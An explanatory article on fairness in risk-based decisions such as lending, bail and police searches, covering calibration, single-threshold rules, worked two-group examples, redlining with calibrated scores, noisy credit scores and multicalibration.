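# Calibration, Threshold Rules and Tests for Disparate Treatment in Risk-Based Decisions

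## Risk scores, thresholds and a worked example with two groups

Calibration, threshold rules and tests for disparate treatment are tools for judging whether decisions based on risk are fair to different groups of people. A lender, a judge or a police officer cannot know what a person will do or is hiding, so they estimate how likely a bad outcome is and act when it seems likely enough. The estimates are calibrated if, among people with the same risk score, the bad outcome is equally common in every group. Under a threshold rule, the decision maker acts on everyone whose score reaches a fixed cut-off and on nobody else. Tests for disparate treatment use records of decisions and their results to find out whether the decision maker applied different risk thresholds to different groups.

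US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe disparate impact as an unjustified adverse effect of a practice on a protected group, whatever the intent.

A policy can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, even when all the counts are correct. Some definitions and a little arithmetic show how.

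### Three decisions

In lending, the decision is whether to deny a loan and the outcome to predict is default. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, describes a credit score in *What is a credit score?* as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to repay a loan on time, based on their credit reports. FICO (2026), the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, notes that each lender has its own policies and that most also consider other information, such as income. A high credit score means a safe borrower, the opposite of a high risk score in most of the fairness literature, but this doesn't matter because one can reverse the scale.

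A judge deciding on bail chooses whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. The outcome to predict is less obvious here, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool for American courts, covers three: a missed court hearing, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent offence. *How the PSA Works*, from the US pretrial-policy project APPR, lists nine factors, including age at the current arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings. Each factor carries points, and the PSA converts the totals into separate scores from 1 to 6 for missed hearings and new arrests, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

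Those scores correspond to probabilities but are not probabilities themselves. An explanatory sheet from Fresno County, California, lists a success rate of 89% for a missed-hearing score of 1 and 85% for a new-arrest score of 2, which means an 11% risk of a missed hearing and a 15% risk of a new arrest. A locally written table then matches scores to conditions of release, and the judge makes the final decision.

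A real bail hearing has more than two possible results. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) reduced these to two, release or detain, and considered one outcome, whether the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. They had COMPAS in mind, a tool criticized in 2016 because, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, it had labelled black defendants risky more than twice as often as white defendants.

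In a police search, the car either already has drugs or a weapon in it or it doesn't, and the officer has to guess which. There is usually no printed score, but *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) models the officer as if there were one. The officer estimates the probability that the driver is carrying contraband from the driver's age and sex, criminal record, signs of nervousness and anything else noticed during the stop, and searches if that probability exceeds a threshold. The model is stylized, as the paper acknowledges, but it separates how suspicious a driver looks from how much suspicion the officer requires before searching, and only a difference in that requirement counts as a double standard.

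### The vocabulary

Write X for everything the decision maker can observe about a person, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the bad outcome would occur and Y = 0 if it would not. The "would" matters. For a rejected applicant, Y = 1 means that she would have defaulted had the lender made the loan. True risk is the probability of the bad outcome given what the decision maker can observe:

r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x)

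Risk in this sense depends on both the person and the evidence about them. A lender who sees an applicant's full credit history and a lender who sees only her postcode may give different figures for her true risk, and both may be right.

A risk score, s(x), is a number meant to estimate r(x), or just to rank people by it. It may be a bad estimate, and it may not be on a probability scale. The PSA's scores, for example, run from 1 to 6.

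The base rate of a group is the share of its members for whom Y = 1. The risk distribution is how true risk is spread across the group's members. The average true risk in a group equals its base rate, so, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, two groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions, no matter what information goes into the estimate. Better information changes the shape of the distribution but not its average. For example, in a group with a base rate of 46%, everyone has a risk of 46% if the decision maker knows only that they belong to the group. With perfect foresight, 46% of them would have a risk of 100% and the rest a risk of zero. Real evidence produces a distribution between these two extremes.

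A threshold rule with cut-off t can now be put in symbols: D = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and D = 0 otherwise. D = 1 means that the decision maker flags the person, and "flagged" will stand for denied, detained or searched, depending on the case. For people for whom the bad outcome would not have occurred, "harmless" is a convenient short word. With G for the group, the usual summary statistics are these:

- **Share flagged**, Pr(D = 1 | G): how much of the group the decision maker acts upon.
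- **Hit rate**, Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G): of the people flagged, the share for whom the bad outcome was real. Other names for it are precision and positive predictive value.
- **False positive rate**, Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G): of the harmless people, the share flagged.
- **False negative rate**, Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1, G): of the people for whom the bad outcome would have occurred, the share not flagged.

The hit rate and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because flagging harmless people worsens both. The denominator is the number of people flagged for the hit rate, and the number of harmless people, flagged or not, for the false positive rate.

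That difference determines which statistics researchers can compute. Police records directly give the hit rate, which is the share of searches that find contraband or other evidence. Riesch and Raphael (2026), in *Racial Disparities in Searches During Police Stops*, analysed 4.7 million stops that 539 California agencies made in 2023. Officers carried out a search in 12.6% of stops, and the hit rate was 27%. They searched white people in 11.3% of stops, with a hit rate of 30%, and Hispanic people in 13.8% of stops, with a hit rate of 25%.

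These are imperfect measures of officers' suspicions because nearly half of the searches took place during an arrest, and officers search during every arrest whether or not they expect to find anything. The results depend on which searches one counts. In the 2024 data, officers found contraband in 20% of searches based on consent alone and in 26% of non-discretionary ones, according to the California Department of Justice's *California Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board Releases Report* (2026).

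False positive rates are harder to compute because an analyst needs to know how many people in the whole group were harmless, and many people's outcomes were never observed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. Pretrial misconduct is observed only if the judge grants bail, and repayment only if the lender extends credit, so a judge who detains a defendant cannot learn whether the detention was necessary. Police have the opposite problem, since they learn what was in the cars they search but not what was in the cars they let go.

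### Two groups, one cut-off

Suppose, in an invented example where everyone's true risk is known, that groups A and B have 1,000 people each and every person's risk is 10%, 40% or 70%. In group A, 200 people are at 10%, 400 at 40% and 400 at 70%. In group B, 600 are at 10%, 300 at 40% and 100 at 70%. The score is perfect in the sense that it equals each person's true risk. The arithmetic is the same whether the bad outcome is default, a violent crime or a gun in the boot of a car.

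Under the single-threshold rule, the decision maker flags everyone in both groups whose score is 35% or higher. This flags everyone at 40% and 70% and nobody at 10%. Any threshold above 10% and up to 40% would flag the same people. The table treats expected numbers of bad outcomes as actual numbers, so it counts 160 bad outcomes among 400 people at 40% risk.

| Group | True risk | People | Bad outcome | Harmless | Flagged at 35%? |
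|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 | No |
| A | 40% | 400 | 160 | 240 | Yes |
| A | 70% | 400 | 280 | 120 | Yes |
| **A, total** | | **1,000** | **460** | **540** | **800 flagged** |
| B | 10% | 600 | 60 | 540 | No |
| B | 40% | 300 | 120 | 180 | Yes |
| B | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 | Yes |
| **B, total** | | **1,000** | **250** | **750** | **400 flagged** |

The totals give base rates of 46% in group A and 25% in group B. The rule flags 800 people in group A. Of these, 160 + 280 = 440 had the bad outcome, so the hit rate is 440/800, or 55%. The other 360 were among the 540 people in the group who did not have the bad outcome, so the false positive rate is 360/540, or 66.7%. The rule misses 20 of the 460 bad outcomes, a false negative rate of 4.3%. The same calculations for group B give quite different results.

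| Under the single-threshold rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 800/1,000 = 80% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Hit rate | 440/800 = 55% | 190/400 = 47.5% |
| False positive rate | 360/540 = 66.7% | 210/750 = 28% |
| False negative rate | 20/460 = 4.3% | 60/250 = 24% |
| Bad outcomes among people not flagged | 20/200 = 10% | 60/600 = 10% |

The two groups match only in the last row, because the example has just one level of risk below the cut-off. If it also included people at 5% and 20% risk, in different proportions in the two groups, that row would generally differ too.

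Both groups face the same threshold, so the gaps between them come from their different risk distributions. The hit rate is the average true risk of the people flagged. In group A, half of these people are at 40% and half at 70%, so the average is 55%. In group B, three out of four are at 40%, so the average is 47.5%. The false positive rate depends on what share of the harmless people fall below the threshold. In group B, 540 of the 750 harmless people do, all at 10%. In group A, only 180 of 540 do. The rule flags the other 360 because the available evidence can't distinguish them from people at the same score who will default or reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a risk distribution and a threshold together determine nearly every statistic of this kind.

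The same thing happens with real data and a far less charged decision, screening for diabetes. In the expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018) estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 American adults. They applied a single threshold, under which anyone with at least a 1.5% risk gets a blood test. It selects 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. The false positive rates are twelve points apart, even though the disease is not much more common in one group than the other (11% against 9%). These are estimated risks, and true risk may differ from them somewhat. Still, it would be odd to conclude from these figures that the threshold is biased against Asian Americans, or in their favour, because the false positives are people without diabetes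 who have had a blood test.

The disparity is harder to dismiss when the decision is about detention rather than a blood test. A harmless member of group A is 2.4 times as likely to be detained as a harmless member of group B, a ratio comparable to the one that started the COMPAS dispute. But the score in the example is exact and the cut-off is 35% for everyone, so two people at 40% risk get the same treatment whichever group they belong to.

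Which group appears to be disadvantaged depends on the statistic. Group A has the higher false positive rate, but group B has the lower hit rate, since more than half of the people flagged there (210 of 400) were harmless, against 45% in group A. A better score is unlikely to remove every discrepancy, and recent work such as *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead examines how far calibration and balanced errors constrain one another when they cannot all hold. Anyone who calls the single-threshold rule fair has to explain why a harmless person's chances of being locked up may depend so heavily on group. Critics who call it unfair, however, cannot identify anyone among the 2,000 people whom it treated differently from someone at the same risk.

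## Calibration: what it guarantees and what it leaves open

Unlike the score in the worked example, real scores are never exact. Nobody can check a real person's score against their true risk, but anyone with enough records can compare many people's scores with what later happened to them. This comparison tests calibration. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) traces calibration's use as a fairness criterion to educational testing in the 1960s, when T. Anne Cleary compared how well test scores predicted the college grades of black and white students.

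### Equal meaning and agreement with frequency

A score has the same meaning in groups A and B if, at every value s that occurs in both,

Pr(Y = 1 | s(X) = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | s(X) = s, G = B)

Among defendants who score 7 out of 10, say, the same share of each group would reoffend. The equation does not tie that share to the number 7. A stronger requirement is that the score agrees with the frequency in each group g:

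Pr(Y = 1 | s(X) = s, G = g) = s

If a score matches the frequency of the bad outcome in every group, 40% of the people in either group who score 40% would have that outcome. Such a score also has equal meaning across groups, which is to say that people with the same score have the bad outcome equally often whatever their group. A score can have equal meaning without matching the frequency. Papers use different names for these two properties. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, call equal meaning "calibration" and the stronger property "well-calibration", while Liu and colleagues call equal meaning "sufficiency" and the stronger property "calibration".

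Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an extreme case, a score equal to one minus true risk. A given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but the score ranks people in reverse order of risk. In the example, people at 10% risk would score 90%, people at 40% would score 60% and people at 70% would score 30%. Among people scoring 90%, one in ten has the bad outcome in each group. A lender who refused everyone scoring 35% or more would turn away the 800 safest people and the 700 in the middle, and lend to the 500 most likely to default.

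This defect is easy to repair. As Garg and colleagues note, the two properties differ only by a mapping, so an analyst can replace each score with how often the bad outcome occurs at that score. Here the mapping turns 90% into 10%, and the score becomes exact. Fresno County's sheet of success rates is such a mapping. The repair works only if a score means the same thing in every group, because otherwise no single table is right for everyone.

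A much easier condition to meet, which *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* calls global calibration, requires scores to match outcome frequencies only in the population as a whole. Giving all 2,000 people in the example a score of 35.5% satisfies it, since 710 of them had the bad outcome. But that score is 10.5 percentage points too low for group A and 10.5 too high for group B. COMPAS had a related flaw in Florida data from 2013 and 2014, where women reoffended less often than men with the same score.

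Calibration within groups is useful in practice because a decision maker who knows someone's score learns nothing more about that person's risk from their group. Without it, anyone who cares about the outcome has a reason to treat people with equal scores differently depending on their group.

### How analysts check it

The usual check is to sort people into bands by score, often ten, and compute the share with the bad outcome in each band, separately for each group. Liu and colleagues did this with a standard data set of 48,842 people, predicting whether each person's annual income was above $50,000. They fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the data and plotted the observed frequency in each score band with a 95% confidence interval. When they compared groups by gender and by race, the intervals overlapped in every band, even when the model had no access to that attribute.

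Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of calibration when a group is small. With 100 people in a band and a frequency of 40%, the interval extends almost ten points on either side, so a score could overstate a group's risk by several points and still pass. With 10,000 people, the margin is about one point.

Calibration also cannot be compared between groups in a score band that contains only one group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* weights the difference between groups at each score by how many people have that score and how evenly the groups are mixed there, so a score where one group is absent has zero weight. Any such comparison requires outcomes, which lenders normally have only for the borrowers they accepted.

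### Why accurate models tend to be calibrated

Developers often get calibration without aiming for it. Most train a model to predict as accurately as possible, and Liu and colleagues proved that this alone pushes the score towards calibration within groups.

A large calibration gap is a sign that the model could still become more accurate. Suppose the developer measures error as the squared difference between the score and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 0 or 1. If members of some group with a score of 30% default 40% of the time, raising their scores to 40% would lower the average squared error among them by 0.1², or 0.01. Training will already have made this change if the model can distinguish these people from others and has enough data to learn the pattern.

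The theorem makes this precise. Define the calibration gap as the average distance between a person's score and the frequency of the bad outcome among members of their group with that score. Then

gap ≤ 4 √((L(s) − L\*) / κ)

Here L(s) is the expected loss of the score, and L\* is the loss of the best possible predictor, which outputs the true risk given all the features and the group. The constant κ depends on how the developer measures error and equals 1 for squared error. The same bound also applies to departures from equal meaning.

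Because the bound depends on the square root of the excess loss, the guarantee is weak unless the excess loss is very small. An excess loss of 0.0001 limits the average gap to 4 points, but an excess loss of 0.01 only limits it to 40. For a single group, the bound is found by dividing the excess loss by the group's share of the population, taking the square root, and multiplying by 2 instead of 4. The scores of a group that makes up 1% of the population could therefore be off by 20 points even when the excess loss is 0.0001. These are upper limits, and the actual gap can be much smaller. The flat score of 35.5% has an excess loss of about 0.011 over a predictor that uses only each person's group. This gives a limit of 42 points, while the actual gap is 10.5.

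Liu and colleagues list three conditions for the excess loss to be small: the class of models must contain a good predictor, there must be enough training examples, and the available features must approximately reveal the group. The flat score fails the third condition because it cannot tell A from B. Failing that condition does no harm if the group adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known. In their experiments, the departure from equal meaning shrank as they added training examples and grew as they removed features.

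A lender who cares only about profit will often pass a calibration test, so passing is weak evidence that the lender was trying to be fair. It is also weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because accurate scores are calibrated but so are some very inaccurate ones.

### Redlining with a calibrated score

Redlining is the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, typically ones where minorities live. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a bank that wants to turn away black applicants without using race. Black and white applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, but black applicants live mostly in neighbourhoods where default rates are high. The bank scores people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history, which would identify many applicants in those neighbourhoods who are likely to repay. Its scores are calibrated, and it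 can cite them to justify refusing nearly every black applicant.

To see the same point in the running example, suppose the 2,000 people live in two districts, East and West, and the bank assigns each person the average risk of their district.

| District and score | Group A at 10% / 40% / 70% | Bad outcomes in A | Group B at 10% / 40% / 70% | Bad outcomes in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, 49% | 130 / 370 / 400 | 441 of 900 | 20 / 100 / 80 | 98 of 200 |
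| West, 19% | 70 / 30 / 0 | 19 of 100 | 580 / 200 / 20 | 152 of 800 |

In each group, 49% of people in the East and 19% of people in the West would default. The score matches the default rate in both groups, so it is calibrated in the strongest sense. With a cut-off of 35%, the bank refuses everyone in the East, which is 90% of group A and 20% of group B. It refuses 130 members of A whose risk of default is only 10%, and it accepts 220 members of B whose risk is 40% or 70% and whom the single-threshold rule would refuse.

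An auditor who compared hit rates would find nothing wrong with the redlining bank, because its hit rate is 49% in both groups. A lender who follows the single-threshold rule would look worse on this measure, because its hit rates differ between the groups.

The bank earns less this way than under the single-threshold rule, because it makes 900 loans instead of 800 but has 171 defaults instead of 80. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, meaning that the decision maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with certain people.

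The argument assumes that members of A and B in the East default at the same rate, and that the bank has information besides the district. If members of A in the East defaulted less often than their neighbours in B, the score would not have the same meaning in both groups, and a calibration check with enough data would detect the difference. If the bank knew only the district, 49% would be the true risk of everyone in the East, and the bank would be treating equal risks equally. The objection is that the bank ignores information it has, and comparing its scores with outcomes does not reveal what it ignored.

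### The pooled-score rule

Corbett-Davies and colleagues generalize the trick beyond neighbourhoods by merging low-risk and high-risk members of a group and giving them all the average score. In the most extreme version, the pooled-score rule, every member of group A gets a score of 46%, everyone in group B keeps their own exact score, and the cut-off stays at 35%.

The pooled score agrees with the frequency, because 46% is group A's base rate. But the rule now flags all of them.

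| | A, single-threshold rule | A, pooled-score rule | B, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| Hit rate | 55% | 46% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate | 66.7% | 100% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 4.3% | 0% | 24% |

Because of the change, 200 people at 10% risk lose their loans or their freedom, while the 600 members of group B at the same risk are unaffected. This is compatible with calibration, which only concerns averages. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the calibration measures commonly used for classifiers need not hold for any particular input.

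Unlike in the neighbourhood scheme, no score value here occurs in both groups. The scores in group B are 10%, 40% and 70%, and nobody in B has 46%. The requirement of equal meaning therefore holds only because there is nothing to compare. The weights in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* would be zero for every score here. The pooled score does pass in substance the test of agreement with frequency. The East and West scores are a more convincing disguise, because both groups have people at both values and the frequencies match at each. They also do not use group membership, which the pooled-score rule requires.

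Pooling can also favour a group. If the cut-off were 50%, the pooled score would put everyone in A below it, including the 400 people at 70% risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a jurisdiction that does this for white defendants, giving them all a low average score so that none of them is detained.

Pooling does reduce measured accuracy. In group A, the average squared error rises from 0.198 with the exact scores to 0.248 with the pooled one. But an auditor who sees only an error of 0.248 can't tell whether the lender discarded information or never had any.

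### Low, medium and high

Many tools report a category instead of a probability. Suppose a court detains everyone in the "high" category, and the people who designed the categories sorted groups A and B as follows.

| Category | Group A | Bad outcomes in A | Group B | Bad outcomes in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 at 10% | 20 of 200 = 10% | 600 at 10% | 60 of 600 = 10% |
| Medium | nobody | – | 200 at 40% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
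| High | 400 at 40%, 400 at 70% | 440 of 800 = 55% | 100 at 40%, 100 at 70% | 110 of 200 = 55% |

In every category that contains both groups, the bad outcome is equally common in both. Yet the court detains all 400 members of A at 40% risk and only 100 of the 300 members of B at the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the same problem with smooth risk distributions. They set lower cut-offs for one group than for the other so that each category has the same average risk in both groups. The labels are calibrated, but some people are detained while others at equal risk are released.

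Categories that use the same cut-offs for both groups usually fail the test. If the designers use two labels and a 35% cut-off for everyone, the "high" category contains exactly the people flagged under the single-threshold rule, and the groups' hit rates are again unequal, at 55% and 47.5%. An auditor who insisted on calibrated labels would reject this scheme and approve the one in the table. The problem shrinks with finer categories, because people in a narrow band have nearly the same risk whatever their group. Anyone checking a coarse scale should therefore ask for the underlying probabilities and look at where the designers drew the lines.

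### When the data say less about one group

In these examples someone blurs the scores on purpose, but the same blurring happens without bad intent when the available records are less informative about one group than about another.

Noise can destroy calibration. Suppose that a score in the running example shows each person's true risk level eight times in ten, and each of the two wrong levels one time in ten, in both groups. Of the 380 people in A who score 70%, 320 really are at 70%, 40 are at 40% and 20 are at 10%, so about 64% have the bad outcome. Of the 170 people in B who score 70%, 80 really are at 70%, 30 are at 40% and 60 are at 10%, so about 44% have the bad outcome. The rates differ even though the chance of a wrong score is the same for everyone, because B has many more low-risk people who can be wrongly scored at 70%.

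An analyst who knows the groups can restore calibration by replacing the 70% with 64% in A and 44% in B. The recalibrated scores are closer to each group's average, and the noisier the original score, the closer they are. If the original score is pure noise, everyone receives their group's base rate, so an honest lender who knows nothing about the members of group A except their group would give them all the pooled score of 46%.

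The best measurements of this problem come from American credit data. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, matched the credit files of 50 million consumers for 2009 to 2017 with property records and marketing data. They studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Rejected mortgage applicants have no mortgage repayment record, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, in the two years after applying. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan on file.

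Blattner and Nelson's main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. A coin toss gives 50% and a perfect score gives 100%. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes. R², another measure of fit, was 18% and 16% lower for the same groups. They had to infer race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and they used the credit bureau's estimates of income. People with the same score also defaulted at different rates depending on their group. Earlier researchers had often read this as bias in the score, but Blattner and Nelson's simulations produced the same pattern from noise alone, as long as the groups differed in underlying risk.

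A better model would not have helped much. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, including machine-learning models with 219 variables from the credit files. Fitting separate models for each group made no meaningful difference to the gap, and neither did giving minority and low-income applicants more weight in training. About half of the gap came from files that showed few loans, short histories, past defaults or only one type of account. The rest was concentrated among people with no default on record, and its cause is less certain. Some of their defaults may go unreported, or these people may be inherently harder to predict.

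In Blattner and Nelson's model of mortgage lending, the standard deviation of the random error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Giving everyone equally precise scores would reduce the disparities in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders currently reject even though lending to them would be efficient. These figures depend on a stylized model that assumes normally distributed risk and noise, so they are less certain than the differences in AUC. But the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, because the two groups' credit files differ so much.

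Better prediction from the same data does not help everyone. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new methods. They distinguish two ways this could happen. A flexible model may capture real relationships between the features and default that a simpler one misses, or it may use combinations of permitted features to infer a characteristic the lender has excluded, such as race.

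When better predictions change people's risk scores, some scores always rise and others fall, because the average stays the same. In group A, moving from the pooled score to exact scores lowers the scores of 600 people and raises those of 400. With a cut-off of 35%, 200 people get a loan they would otherwise have been refused. With a cut-off of 50%, 400 people are refused a loan they would otherwise have had. Whether a group gains depends on where its average risk lies relative to the cut-off and on how its members' scores are spread.

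### Multicalibration

The main technical reply to the redlining bank is to require calibration in many more groups. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) consider a learning algorithm that assigns the same low chance of repayment to everyone in a disadvantaged community instead of identifying the members who would repay. Their answer, multicalibration, requires the score to be calibrated for every group on a long list. The list might include every group defined by a combination of four recorded attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can pick out. The groups can overlap and need not relate to race or sex.

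Let C be a collection of subsets of the population and α a small tolerance. A score is α-calibrated on a subset S if we can set aside at most a fraction α of S so that, for every value v, the remaining members with score v have an average true risk within α of v. The score is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every S in C.

The algorithm is a patient search for mistakes:

1. Give everyone a score of 50%.
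2. Go through every subset in C and every band of scores. Skip combinations that contain too few people, and estimate the frequency of the bad outcome in the others.
3. If the frequency is further from the average score than the tolerance allows, shift the scores of these people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no combination needs a correction.

Each correction reduces the sum of squared distances between the scores and true risk by at least a fixed amount. Because that sum starts finite and cannot fall below zero, the correction procedure must stop after a limited number of steps.

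The algorithm can also start from an existing score, such as the pooled 46% for group A. Suppose the records include employment, and the 200 people in A at 10% risk are exactly those with ten years in the same job. If C contains this subset, the algorithm lowers their score from 46% to 10%, the frequency of the bad outcome among them. That leaves 800 people at 46%, of whom 440, or 55%, have the bad outcome. If C also contains group A as a whole, the next pass raises the score of these 800 to 55%. With a cut-off of 35%, the decision maker now flags the same people as under the single-threshold rule. The average squared error in A has dropped from 0.248 to 0.216. Reducing it to 0.198 would require a subset in C that separates the people at 40% from those at 70%.

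Accuracy improves here, as is typical. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that making an existing predictor multicalibrated raises its mean squared distance from true risk by less than 6α at worst, and that if the procedure changes the scores a lot, they get closer to true risk. A lender therefore loses very little accuracy by adopting it. The main drawback is the computation required. The number of recorded outcomes the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of subsets in C, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of subsets. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that no algorithm is likely to avoid this in general, because multicalibration is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe is intractable for many natural collections of subsets.

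Multicalibration is a good safeguard against a bank that has income and credit histories but still scores applicants by district, as long as someone other than the bank chooses C. If C contains only the two groups, the two districts and their combinations, the scores of 49% and 19% are calibrated for every set in C.

Multicalibration does not solve the problem of thin credit files. The subsets in C must be definable from the available data, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may mean little when the attributes are too limited to identify the qualified members of a group, or when lenders have made too few loans to the group to learn from. If the only thing on record is that someone belongs to A, the pooled score of 46% is already multicalibrated on every subset that the data can define. The method also takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it can't correct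 for bias in them.

The remedy for applicants with thin credit files has to be new information, but lenders' own decisions hinder its collection. Blattner and Nelson describe how unequal access to credit leads to unequal credit files later. When a bank refuses an applicant because her file is thin, she does not get the loan that would have added to her credit history.

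## Single-threshold rules and the claim that they treat people alike

Even with good scores, someone has to choose the cut-off, and the 35% in the running example has so far been arbitrary. A cut-off can be calculated from the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. The same calculation is the basis of the main argument for giving every group the same cut-off.

### Where the cut-off comes from

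A decision can turn out in four ways. Write b₁₁ for the benefit of flagging someone for whom the bad outcome was real, and b₀₀ for the benefit of leaving a harmless person alone. Write c₁₀ for the cost of flagging a harmless person, and c₀₁ for the cost of missing a bad outcome. For someone with true risk r, the two choices have these expected values:

flag: r b₁₁ − (1 − r) c₁₀

leave alone: (1 − r) b₀₀ − r c₀₁

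The first rises with r and the second falls. Corbett-Davies and colleagues solve for the point where they meet, and flagging is the better choice when

r ≥ (b₀₀ + c₁₀) / (b₀₀ + b₁₁ + c₀₁ + c₁₀)

Suppose a lender earns 35 on a repaid loan and loses 65 on a default. Compared with lending, refusing a good borrower costs 35 and refusing a bad one saves 65. The other two terms are zero, so the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is at least 35/100.

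Bail has a simpler version. A detention costs the same whether or not the defendant was harmless, and it prevents a crime only if he was not. The formula then reduces to

r ≥ cost of acting / harm prevented

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the judge should detain defendants whose risk is 50% or higher. A cut-off of 35% means that a detention does 35% as much harm as preventing a crime does good.

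Flagging a person with risk r has an average value of r − 0.35, measured in prevented harms. That is −0.25 for a person at 10% risk, 0.05 at 40% and 0.35 at 70%. The single-threshold rule prevents 630 harms and flags 1,200 people, for a value of 630 − 0.35 × 1,200 = 210. The pooled-score rule, which gives everyone in group A a score of 46%, prevents 20 more harms but flags 200 more people, for a value of 650 − 0.35 × 1,400 = 160. The loss of 50 comes entirely from flagging the 200 members of A at 10% risk.

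### One threshold or several

The value of a decision rule d with cost c is the population average of d(X)(r(X) − c). Group membership affects this value only through r. The decision maker maximizes the average by flagging everyone with r ≥ c and nobody else.

This is the first part of a theorem that Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017. In the second part, the decision maker must also flag equal shares of each group, or of the harmless people in each group. The best rule is still a threshold within each group, but the thresholds generally differ between groups. The proof assumes that risk is spread continuously, so that any required share has a threshold that produces it. When many people have the same risk, as in the running example, the decision maker may have to choose among them by lottery.

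If the judge must detain the same proportion of each group, the best choice is to detain the riskiest people in each. In the running example the best common share is 40%, so the judge detains the 400 members of A at 70% risk and the 400 members of B at 40% or 70% risk. The risk cut-off is then somewhere above 40% for A and at or below 40% for B. The value drops from 210 to 190.

The case of equal false positive rates needs a longer argument. Suppose a judge detains ten people at 10% risk while releasing others in the same group at 70%. Nine of the ten would not offend. If the judge releases them and instead detains thirty people at 70% risk, nine of the thirty would not offend, so the false positive rate stays the same, but the detentions prevent 21 crimes instead of one. The exchange detains twenty more people and prevents twenty more crimes, so it adds 20(1 − c) to the value, or 13 when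 c is 0.35. Any rule that passes over riskier people for safer ones in the same group allows an exchange like this, so only a threshold within each group can be the best rule. The argument also works if the false positive rates only have to be within some tolerance of each other.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also found a loss from these constraints in Florida court data. The loss can occur even when base rates are equal, because two groups with the same average risk but a different spread of risk will usually have unequal shares above any common cut-off.

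### Equal risk, equal treatment

The case that a single threshold is fair rests on a further claim, that people who pose the same risk should get the same decision. The equal-share rule just described jails 300 members of B at 40% risk and releases 400 members of A at the same risk. A jailed member of B could reasonably ask why, and the answer would have to mention her group. Under a single threshold, a judge never has to cite group membership to explain why two people at the same risk got different decisions.

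Biswas, Barman and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, defend this idea partly because it protects groups that nobody specified. A rule adjusted to be fair by race may leave women of the advantaged race worse off, whereas "same risk, same decision" applies to them too. They measure a policy's departure from the ideal as the share of people who would get a different decision under a single threshold on true risk. On this measure, the pooled-score rule departs by 10% (200 people of 2,000) and the equal-share rule by 20%. Yet the pooled-score rule loses 50 in value and the equal-share rule only 20. The rankings differ because the measure ignores how close people are to the cut-off, so it counts a person at 40% risk the same as one at 10%.

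The claim depends heavily on applying the threshold to true risk. The redlining bank and the pooled-score rule also apply a 35% cut-off to everyone, but their scores blur differences in risk. The COMPAS scores in the Florida data are a milder case. Among defendants who scored seven, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A court that detained everyone who scored seven or above would therefore have set a lower risk threshold for women than for men.

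Biswas and colleagues set two conditions for judging a policy by this standard. The outcome must be something one can record objectively, such as whether a car contained a weapon, and the data must represent the whole population, not just the people whom earlier decision makers approved or searched. They suggest getting such data by making some decisions at random, which is much easier to accept for airport screening than for bail.

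### People who differ in more than risk

The formula uses the same cost of acting for everyone. Detaining a mother who is the sole carer of her children probably costs more than detaining someone who lives alone. If so, her threshold should be higher. The same reasoning can apply to groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite Huq's *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) for the possibility that detaining black defendants costs society more than detaining white defendants, which could justify different thresholds.

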